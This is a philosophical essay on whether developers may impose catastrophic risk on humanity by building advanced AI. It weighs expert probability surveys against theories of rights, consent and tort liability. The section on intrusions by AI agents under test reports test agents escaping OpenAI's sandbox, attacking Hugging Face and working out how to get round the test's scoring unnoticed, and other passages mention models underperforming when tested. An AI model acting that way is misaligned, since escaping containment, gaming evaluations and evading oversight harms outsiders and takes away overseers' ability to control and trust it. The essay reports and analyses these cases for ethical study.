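### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would obviously refuse. Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, faced a similar choice when deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

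Häggström accepts that the cases differ. A useful AI model does far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. The driver also asks his passengers first, and nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. It is doubtful that the last difference does, because an unknown probability could be far below 1%. The comparison works only if there is some other reason to think the danger is substantial.

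Häggström's reason is that people could probably build a machine far better than any human at the things that matter for taking over the world, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the greatest possible intelligence. Unless its developers gave it the right goals, it might pursue other goals at the expense of human welfare. Researchers have already found AI systems misbehaving in ways that developers had tried to prevent. He thinks the timing is the most debatable part. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagree about whether AI systems will start building better AI systems at an ever faster rate, and many others in the field reject the idea.

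Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and recommended further research, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

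The physicists' report is dated 1946, so its last sentence doesn't prove what officials had read before the test. The example is still useful because we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Given all the facts, the test never put the whole world in danger, just as Steigleder's companion was never in danger from the empty pistol. If the test wrongly endangered everybody, it did so only relative to the evidence people had in 1945. Building advanced AI may likewise endanger others only relative to the evidence available now. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability has to describe how strongly the evidence supports expecting one.

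### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest large survey of people who publish research on AI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

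For one question in the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

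The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reports much lower figures for a different outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

These estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything so deadly happened. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100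 billion of damage.

Some current and former employees of AI companies are more worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

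Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, described a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but gave no number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people, considered a much smaller catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that they estimated a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds further safeguards.

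| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | Median 2% |
| The 272 experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
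| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

A more recent survey asked researchers to rate plausibility rather than give a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

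Developers also rate their own models, but these ratings usually measure what a model could do rather than how likely it is to do it. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated a model from Low to Critical on four dangerous abilities: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. The highest rating became the model's overall risk level. A very capable model might be unlikely to cause harm if its safeguards are good, so the rating can't replace the probability in an estimate of expected harm.

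Häggström also doubts that the tests are reliable. No finite number of them can cover every situation a model will encounter after release, and a capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's 2025 revision listed deliberate underperformance in tests among the abilities the company did not yet test for.

### How much a single number can show

None of these figures measures the danger the way past accident counts measure the danger of driving. AI Impacts' question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects everyone to die might give the same answer as one who expects people to survive without control of their future. Accounts of the estimate attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also differ on which outcome it covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports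 that he put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes him as estimating a 25% chance of extinction, a much narrower outcome.

Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change forecasts about AI. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why some occupations would remain impossible to automate for 56 years after machines could do every task better than people.

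Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of researchers may include too many who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because they now publish less at the venues it recruited from.

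Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the higher estimates, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

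Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making people state exactly what would happen and by when, then waiting to see who was right. This method can't test a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock is now involved in a project that uses AI models to forecast enormous disasters as well as smaller ones that we can observe. Its forecasts give a chance of under 0.5% that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2030, and under 5% by 2050. But a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence of accuracy about unprecedented ones. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% "not unreasonable" but says that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

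Someone who thinks the danger slight might conclude that the first premise has no support. That would be too quick, because even low estimates are large compared with the risks that philosophers discuss. The lowest median from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030, if progress is slow. Even if the catastrophe killed only 10% of people, the average person's chance of dying in it would be

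0.0008 × 0.1 = 0.00008,

or one in 12,500. That is 48 times the risk in low-risk roulette. The comparison isn't exact, since the figure covers the whole industry over several years and the game is a single act. The estimate could also be much too high. But a defender of AI development who relies on the risk being negligible has to believe that these comparatively unworried experts have overestimated it many times over.

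Häggström argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. This seems fair, since they create the danger and know most about it. But nobody can prove that a risk is zero, so he still needs to say how small the risk must be.

### A 2% limit for each release

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%. He thinks a risk of that size might be worth accepting because humanity already faces other threats to its survival, and AI might save us from them.

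The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives this hope little support. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% and AI's share of the total is about 30%, which suggests a total of roughly

0.02 / 0.3 ≈ 7%.

The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, but these experts seem to expect rapid progress to add more danger than it removes.

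Häggström doesn't state his own limit. He says that it is far below the present risk, which he believes is in double-digit percentages. One might hope to derive a limit from expected deaths. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

expected deaths, which is a lot for one product. But Häggström hesitates to forbid a release on this basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd results. Crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war.

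He is more confident that nobody should apply Aaronson's 2% to each new model separately. Aaronson meant it as a limit for AI development as a whole. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from OpenAI's competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is

- after 10 releases: 0.98^10 ≈ 82%
- after 34 releases: 0.98^34 ≈ 50.3%
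- after 35 releases: 0.98^35 ≈ 49.3%

So after 35 releases, a catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened. To keep the total risk across all of them at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all advanced models share a fatal flaw, and that the flaw would appear at the first release. Then the total risk from 35 releases is still 2%, and surviving the first shows that the rest are safe. But developers release new models because they are more capable than the old ones, and surviving a weak model is poor evidence about a much stronger one. Häggström's warning doesn't depend on the exact number of releases. Someone who accepts each risk because it falls below a limit can still accept far too much risk in total, and with AI releases the same people bear the risk every time.

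### Harm that passes through the AI or its users

Even if the risk is large, a developer might deny imposing it. Unlike a Russian roulette player, who pulls the trigger himself, a developer only builds a system that may later do something harmful or that someone else may misuse. Most researchers in the Cybernews survey thought the major risks lay in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

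The AI's own behaviour is the easier case. Companies increasingly give AI systems a goal and some freedom to pursue it with little supervision. These systems, called agents, may do something dangerous or illegal on the way to the goal, as the Los Angeles Times explains. Suppose a man breeds a powerful dog, knows that he can't predict what it will do, and lets it loose in a park. He endangers the people there even though he never told it to bite anyone. A developer with good evidence that its agents may escape its control seems to be in a similar position.

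Developers would still have a part in the risk even if advanced AI agents were responsible for their own choices in a way that dogs are not. If you hire an armed guard after learning that he might shoot at passers-by, you endanger them, even though he is a responsible adult who decides whether to shoot. MacAskill and Mogensen's arms dealer also seems to do harm through another person's free choice. The relevant difference between these cases and that of the shopper whose trip changes who will be born is that the employer and the dealer had reason to expect the danger.

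Misuse is harder because almost any useful product can help a criminal. A shop that sells kitchen knives doesn't seem to impose a risk of stabbing on the whole town, but selling a knife to a man who had just threatened his wife would be different. Whether a seller imposes a risk seems to depend on how much the product adds to what the user could have done anyway, whether the seller has reason to expect misuse, and how easily the seller could prevent it. An AI model that helps people write letters is like the ordinary knife, but a model that would give many strangers a new ability to kill large numbers of people is not, even if almost none of them would use it that way.

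The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports on a study of 272 experts, divides responsibility for a risk into obligation, capability and causal influence. Causal influence, the extent to which someone causes or contributes to the harm, is the part that bears on who imposes a risk. A government may have the power and the duty to stop a dangerous release without having created the danger, while a developer may have all three kinds of responsibility.

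It is also unclear when a developer begins to impose risk on others. This could happen before release. Häggström points out that developers have to run a model internally to test it, which exposes the testers to risk if the model is good at manipulating people, and everyone else if it can break out of the test.

### Many developers and one catastrophe

Several companies are building advanced AI at once, and each could say that it adds only a small share of the danger. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The total risk is

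1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

If one developer stopped and the others carried on as before, the total risk would fall to about 7.8%, so that developer was adding 1.8 percentage points to everyone's chance of death. The other four developers don't reduce its contribution in a way that should comfort the people it endangers. A developer may reply that stopping wouldn't help because a competitor would take over its work, but even if that is true, the developer is still endangering people now.

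Each company's share of a risk is not always so easy to separate. One company might discover a training method that another uses to build a dangerous model, creating a 2% risk that needed them both. If either had stopped, the whole 2% would have disappeared, so measuring shares by the difference each company makes gives each 2%, for a total of 4%. In another case, two companies might release the same dangerous design when one release is enough to cause the catastrophe. Neither makes any difference if the other goes ahead, so the same measure gives each a share of zero. Since it would be absurd to conclude that nobody imposed the risk, it is more sensible to conclude that the companies impose it together, even though they are rivals with no common plan.

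In McCarthy's river case, each person downstream faced only a tiny risk. By contrast, a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone would give each person a 2% chance of death, however many others share the risk.

### Intrusions by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of their investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to get round it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr.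 Other developers, including Anthropic, soon disclosed similar incidents.

Hugging Face's main complaint is that the agents got into its systems, not that they put those systems at risk, although people often cite these incidents as examples of the risk from AI. A company's right to keep others out of its computers is like your right to keep a stranger off your sofa, and someone can infringe it without doing any damage. So Hugging Face doesn't need to estimate a probability or show that people have a right not to be endangered. Thomson, who rejects the Risk Thesis but accepts property rights, could agree that someone infringed the company's rights.

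If OpenAI did not intend the agents to enter another company's systems, as it might say, that affects how much blame it deserves more than whether Hugging Face has a complaint. Similarly, if a farmer's cattle push through a weak fence and trample the garden next door, the neighbour has a complaint against him even though he wanted the cattle to stay in the field. Whether the farmer was also careless depends on what he knew about the fence and the cattle.

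The intrusion is also evidence about the larger risk. It shows that agents can act together outside the limits their developer set without the people in charge noticing, and that a test meant to make AI safer can put outsiders at risk. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because trying to beat a test is very different from trying to take over the world.

If Hugging Face accepted an apology and compensation, that might settle its complaint about the intrusion. Someone whose data and property the agents never touched has no such complaint. If she objects that OpenAI endangered her life by building systems it couldn't reliably contain, she needs a right against risk.

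## What each theory says about building potentially catastrophic AI

A right against risk would give that person a complaint, but whether her complaint is strong enough to stop a project depends on the theory of rights. To compare the theories, suppose a company is about to launch an AI system. With probability *p*, the system kills all eight billion people. Otherwise it brings nearly everyone large benefits, such as cures for diseases and longer lives. The company doesn't want to harm anyone, and it hasn't asked anyone's permission.

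| *p* | Each person's risk, compared with low-risk roulette | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.6 times | 8,000 |
| 1% | 6,000 times | 80 million |
| 10% | 60,000 times | 800 million |

Nozick, Thomson and McCarthy published their theories decades before any company faced such a choice. Hansson, Frick and Smith use examples such as factories, vaccines and revolvers. Applying their theories to the launch therefore requires inference, and these philosophers might dispute the conclusions.

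### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks developing it is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI that could cure disease and ageing might prevent many future deaths.

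His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. On either assumption, launching at 10% is better for the average person than never launching.

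It might still be better to wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's model, an average person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. If *p* starts at 10% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only one percentage point, and his basic formula favours launching immediately. If research instead halves *p* each year, the formula favours waiting about 19 months, until *p* is about 3.4%. If *p* starts at 1%, it favours launching immediately even if research would halve *p* every year.

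The wait is usually longer if people care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing briefly. He says his models don't by themselves support any policy. A badly designed pause could, for instance, drive development into secret or military programmes.

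The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation greatly improves her prospects. So even if Bostrom is right about what is in everyone's interests, the launch could still infringe everyone's rights.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper doesn't mention consent, counts only people now alive, and mostly ignores what they want apart from long and pleasant lives. He cares about future generations, and he doubts, without citing a survey, that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Under a theory of rights, a person's refusal would matter even if accepting the gamble were in her interests.

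In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would repeat the paper's surgery comparison without its qualifications. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be part of a more complex view. Häggström thinks such disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for his reckless conclusions. That is a fair worry about the paper's influence, but it isn't an objection to the calculation.

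### Asking the people at risk

Doctors need informed consent from each patient, but nobody could get it from everyone on Earth. Häggström accepts Hansson's point that giving each person a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people. He therefore asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

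A majority vote isn't consent in the sense that matters to a theory of rights, because only the holder of a claim can waive it. If 60% of people voted for the launch, 3.2 billion would not have agreed to it. A defender of the vote should argue that it is a fair way to decide when to override those people's rights. That would justify the launch less strongly than consent, but much more strongly than the company's own decision to go ahead.

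Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of "a form of tyranny" because they endanger humanity without its permission. It imagines the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest him. The comparison is effective because it relies on the company's own estimate of the danger, so critics don't have to prove the compound would explode. The charge of tyranny also fits Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of risk as domination.

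The essay argues more from democracy than from individual rights, and cites polls to show that the public dislikes AI. In one, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. We can't infer from this how they would vote on a one-in-a-million risk in return for cures. If a majority voted in favour, the democratic complaint would disappear, but a right against risk would still protect those who voted against.

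*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues from the human right to life that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. On this approach, governments may have to act even if the developer has wronged no one. But according to the paper, AI could also help protect life, for example by limiting disease outbreaks, so the same right may sometimes favour using it. Someone would still have to decide how much danger those benefits justify.

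### Payment, danger and eight billion claims

As Nozick saw, compensating victims is impossible if nobody is left to pay or be paid. The company could instead pay everyone in advance. If we again value a death at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk would cost it $10 per person, or $80 billion in total. A 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion, which is several times the world's annual output.

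Nozick would probably prohibit the launch at 1% and 10%. He objected to letting one party take what it wants and set the terms of the exchange, which counts against the company treating the benefits of a successful launch as sufficient payment. He also excused people from seeking consent when they couldn't tell whom they might injure, but here the company knows that everyone is at risk. If the company had other profitable products, a ban wouldn't disadvantage it in his sense, so nobody would owe it compensation.

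On Thomson's view, the launch is wrong if it imposes a high risk of death without enough to justify it. A 10% risk isn't much lower than the one in six risk of Russian roulette, so the benefits would have to be extraordinary. At one in a million, more ordinary benefits might be enough. But she would deny that the risk itself infringes a claim. The launch would infringe people's claims only if it failed and killed everyone.

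Her High-Threshold Thesis also gives the public little protection here, because it covers only infringements. Unless she extended it to risks, the company could count every small convenience that the system might bring to eight billion people in favor of building it.

McCarthy would say that the launch infringes eight billion rights at any of the three probabilities, and ask whether the benefits sufficiently outweigh the burden. Suppose again that they must be at least ten times the expected harm, and measure both in years of life for someone with 40 years left. If success would add 20 years, the figures are:

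- at 1%: an expected loss of 0.4 years and an expected gain of 19.8
- at 10%: an expected loss of 4 years and an expected gain of 18

The company may launch at a 1% risk but not at a 10% risk. If success would add 1,360 years, as Bostrom assumes, the expected gain at a 10% risk would be 1,224 years, and the launch would easily pass.

McCarthy doesn't have to accept that last result, because he allows that some burdens may be too great for any benefit to justify. He also thinks people should normally seek consent before infringing a right unless asking would be too onerous. A company that spends years preparing a launch has a weaker excuse for not asking than someone who urgently needs a drug.

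### Limits on probability and the need for explanation

Suppose people have a right against a risk of death only if it is at least one in 500,000. A single launch that gives each person a one-in-a-million risk of death then infringes nobody's right, while a launch with a 1% or 10% risk infringes everyone's. After two one-in-a-million launches, the combined risk is still just under the limit, and a third launch pushes it over. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could permit shooting both skiers because each skier bore only his own risk, but here the same people bear the risks of all three launches.

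Song would permit imposing even a high risk if doing so is expected to prevent a disaster, or if other people may impose the same risk on the agent. A developer could appeal to the first condition by claiming that AI will prevent pandemics, but would need to show that this is likely. The developer could appeal to the second by saying that everyone else is free to build such a system, but this is a poor defence because people who can't afford the computers can't use that freedom.

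On Smith's theory, the risk depends on how much special explanation a catastrophe would need. Suppose engineers could specify a system's goals exactly and check that it had them. If it then killed everyone, the specification or the check must have failed. But nobody fully understands what current training methods produce, and Häggström cites systems that misbehaved despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If many different goals are equally compatible with the training, a dangerous goal may need no more explanation than a safe one, just as the bullet has to be in some chamber. The normic risk could then be high even if *p* were one in a million.

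To kill everyone, however, a system with a dangerous goal would also need the ability to do it, and people would have to fail to stop it. With good safeguards, that failure might need a lot of explanation. The 2026 intrusions make it look less abnormal for agents to get past safeguards, but that is only one of the steps to catastrophe. We can't get a verdict from Smith's theory until we know what would normally stop the system, and changing *p* alone doesn't change the verdict.

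### People with different amounts to lose

Hansson would permit the launch if it belonged to an equitable system of risk-taking that worked to the advantage of each person exposed. A benefit to the average person isn't enough, because some people have much more to lose. Suppose success would add five years to every life. With *p* at 10%, the expected years left are:

- for someone who otherwise has 60 years left: 0.9 × 65 = 58.5
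- for someone who otherwise has 5 years left: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The younger person loses 1.5 years and the older one gains 4, so the launch fails Hansson's test unless the company offers the younger person something more. At 1% both would gain. Bostrom recognises this kind of conflict, saying that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people, and that prioritising the worst off would usually favour an earlier date.

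Hansson would also ask whether each person gets a fair share of the gains. The company's investors might become far richer than anyone else while bearing no more of the danger. They and the staff would die in a catastrophe too, but that does little to justify the risk, because being allowed to gamble with your own life doesn't entitle you to gamble with your neighbours' lives.

*Ex ante* contractualists compare the strongest complaints on each side. In this example, the older person would lose more if the launch were cancelled than the younger person would if it went ahead, so Frick's view favours launching at 10%, even though Hansson's test forbids it.

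Frick's view has a more troubling result when the company could wait. Suppose that a year's delay would cut *p* from 10% to 5%, and that a patient will die within the year unless the new system saves her. An immediate launch gives her a 90% chance of survival, and a delay gives her none. Waiting would improve a healthy person's chances by only about five percentage points. The patient's complaint is far stronger, so the company should launch now. But if the system could save everyone who would otherwise die that year, the expected deaths would be:

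- launching now: 800 million
- waiting a year: about 62 million from ordinary causes and 397 million from the launch, or 459 million in total

Frick might say, as he did about the miners, that the total loss of life matters too. A contractualist could also deny that the patient may demand a cure at such a risk to everyone else. A healthy person, it seems, could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company risk her life for somebody else's treatment.

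Even a person who stands to gain decades of life might reasonably object to the launch. She may accept that the gamble is a good one and still resent a company for taking it on her behalf when it could have asked or waited. Scanlon's theory can count this objection as a personal reason, though it is hard to say how strong it is compared with the complaint of someone who will die without the launch.

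### Where weighted and absolute duties part

A duty not to kill can have a finite weight. Suppose that it counts 100 times as heavily as saving a life, as in the example of the skiers, and that a successful launch would save every person now alive from an early death. For each person, the reasons are:

| *p* | Against launching | For launching |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001 | almost 1 |
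| 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 |

The company may launch if *p* is one in a million. It may not launch if *p* is 1%, though that case is close, and it clearly may not if *p* is 10%. If success would save only one person in a hundred, *p* would have to be below about one in 10,000 for the launch to be permissible.

Verdicts vary more under absolute duties. If the duty forbids only intentional killing, the company may launch at any of these probabilities, because it doesn't intend to kill anyone. If the duty forbids imposing more than a 5% risk of death on any person, the company may launch at 1% but not at 10%.

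The Stanford Encyclopedia's subtler method gives the strictest result. If the value of saving lives can never exceed 100 and each killing counts as −1,000, a one in a million risk to eight billion people has an expected disvalue of

8,000 × 1,000 = 8 million.

No benefit could outweigh this. A drive with a one in a million chance of killing one person has an expected disvalue of only 0.001. So this absolutist may drive to the airport, but may launch the system only if *p* is below about one in 80 billion.

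Bostrom notes that *p* could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 800 million people at random would give each person the same 10% risk as a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone. An absolutist who forbids only acts that are certain to kill would forbid the first launch but permit the second. That seems hard to defend, since the second might also end the human species.

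### Making near misses expensive

After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be no courts to award damages. The law professor Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In a Noema essay, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so it would have no further financial reason to avoid a worse disaster.

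Suppose a company worth $50 billion launches a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is

1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1 billion.

But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $5 million.

Weil's solution, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, is to add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for. These payments, on top of compensation for the claimant's loss, would reflect the catastrophe the system might have caused. If the launch had a 10% chance of leading to such a near miss, punitive damages of $10 billion would raise the company's expected costs by $1 billion, giving the company a financial reason to make the system safer before launching it.

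Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says that American law now requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He also proposes replacing the negligence requirement with strict liability, under which a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. In Noema he compares developing the most advanced AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

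The proposal works best when the expected harm is small enough for someone to pay for. A one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to $80 billion of expected harm, so if the chance of a near miss is 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $800 billion. If the chance of killing everyone is 1%, the expected harm is $800 trillion. No company or insurer could pay that even if a near miss were certain, so only a rule that stopped the launch would be enough.

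Weil accepts that his approach has other limits. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he says that liability deals poorly with uninsurable dangers that are unlikely to come with warning signs. For example, a system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. He also thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold a leading company liable for making competitors less careful through its progress.

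His proposal fits a right against risk awkwardly. The person harmed in the near miss would receive money calculated from the danger to everyone else. This makes sense as deterrence, but it isn't corrective justice, because the payment doesn't match her loss, and the other people the company endangered receive nothing.

Reactions have partly been about how much tort law can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wanted it mainly to fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main policy problem. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites the example of nuclear power in recommending clear liability and compulsory insurance. He thinks these would direct resources into modelling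 risks and designing safer systems, but doesn't regard them as a substitute for regulation.

According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, most objections come from people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic or that the reforms are politically possible. Others object to strict liability itself. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that a strict rule for businesses could hurt the people it is supposed to protect through its effect on insurance costs.

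Weil's proposal also includes compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which he would defend strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers might demand precautions before anything went wrong, which would help with dangers that give no warning, but neither they nor the company could cover the project with the 1% risk.

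The table gives the verdicts on a single launch under these illustrative figures. Only Bostrom and Häggström drew theirs about AI.

| Theory or author | One in a million | 1% | 10% | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Permissible if the company pays everyone | Prohibit | Prohibit | Inference |
| Thomson | Probably permissible | Wrong unless the benefits are very large | Wrong unless the benefits are extraordinary | Inference |
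| McCarthy, if success adds 20 years | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Inference |
| Right against risks of at least one in 500,000 | No infringement | Infringes everyone's right | Infringes everyone's right | Inference |
| Smith's normic risk | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on the safeguards | Inference |
| Hansson, if success adds five years | Permissible if people share the gains fairly | Permissible if people share the gains fairly | Unfair to the young | Inference |
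| *Ex ante* contractualism, if success adds five years | Launch | Launch | Launch | Inference |
| Duty not to kill, weighted at 100 | Permissible | Narrowly wrong | Wrong | Inference |
| Absolute duty, with a capped value for lives saved | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Inference |
| Bostrom's simplest model | Raises life expectancy | Raises life expectancy | Raises life expectancy | His own result |
| Häggström | Hesitates to forbid it | Objects, as in the taxi case | Unacceptable | His own view |
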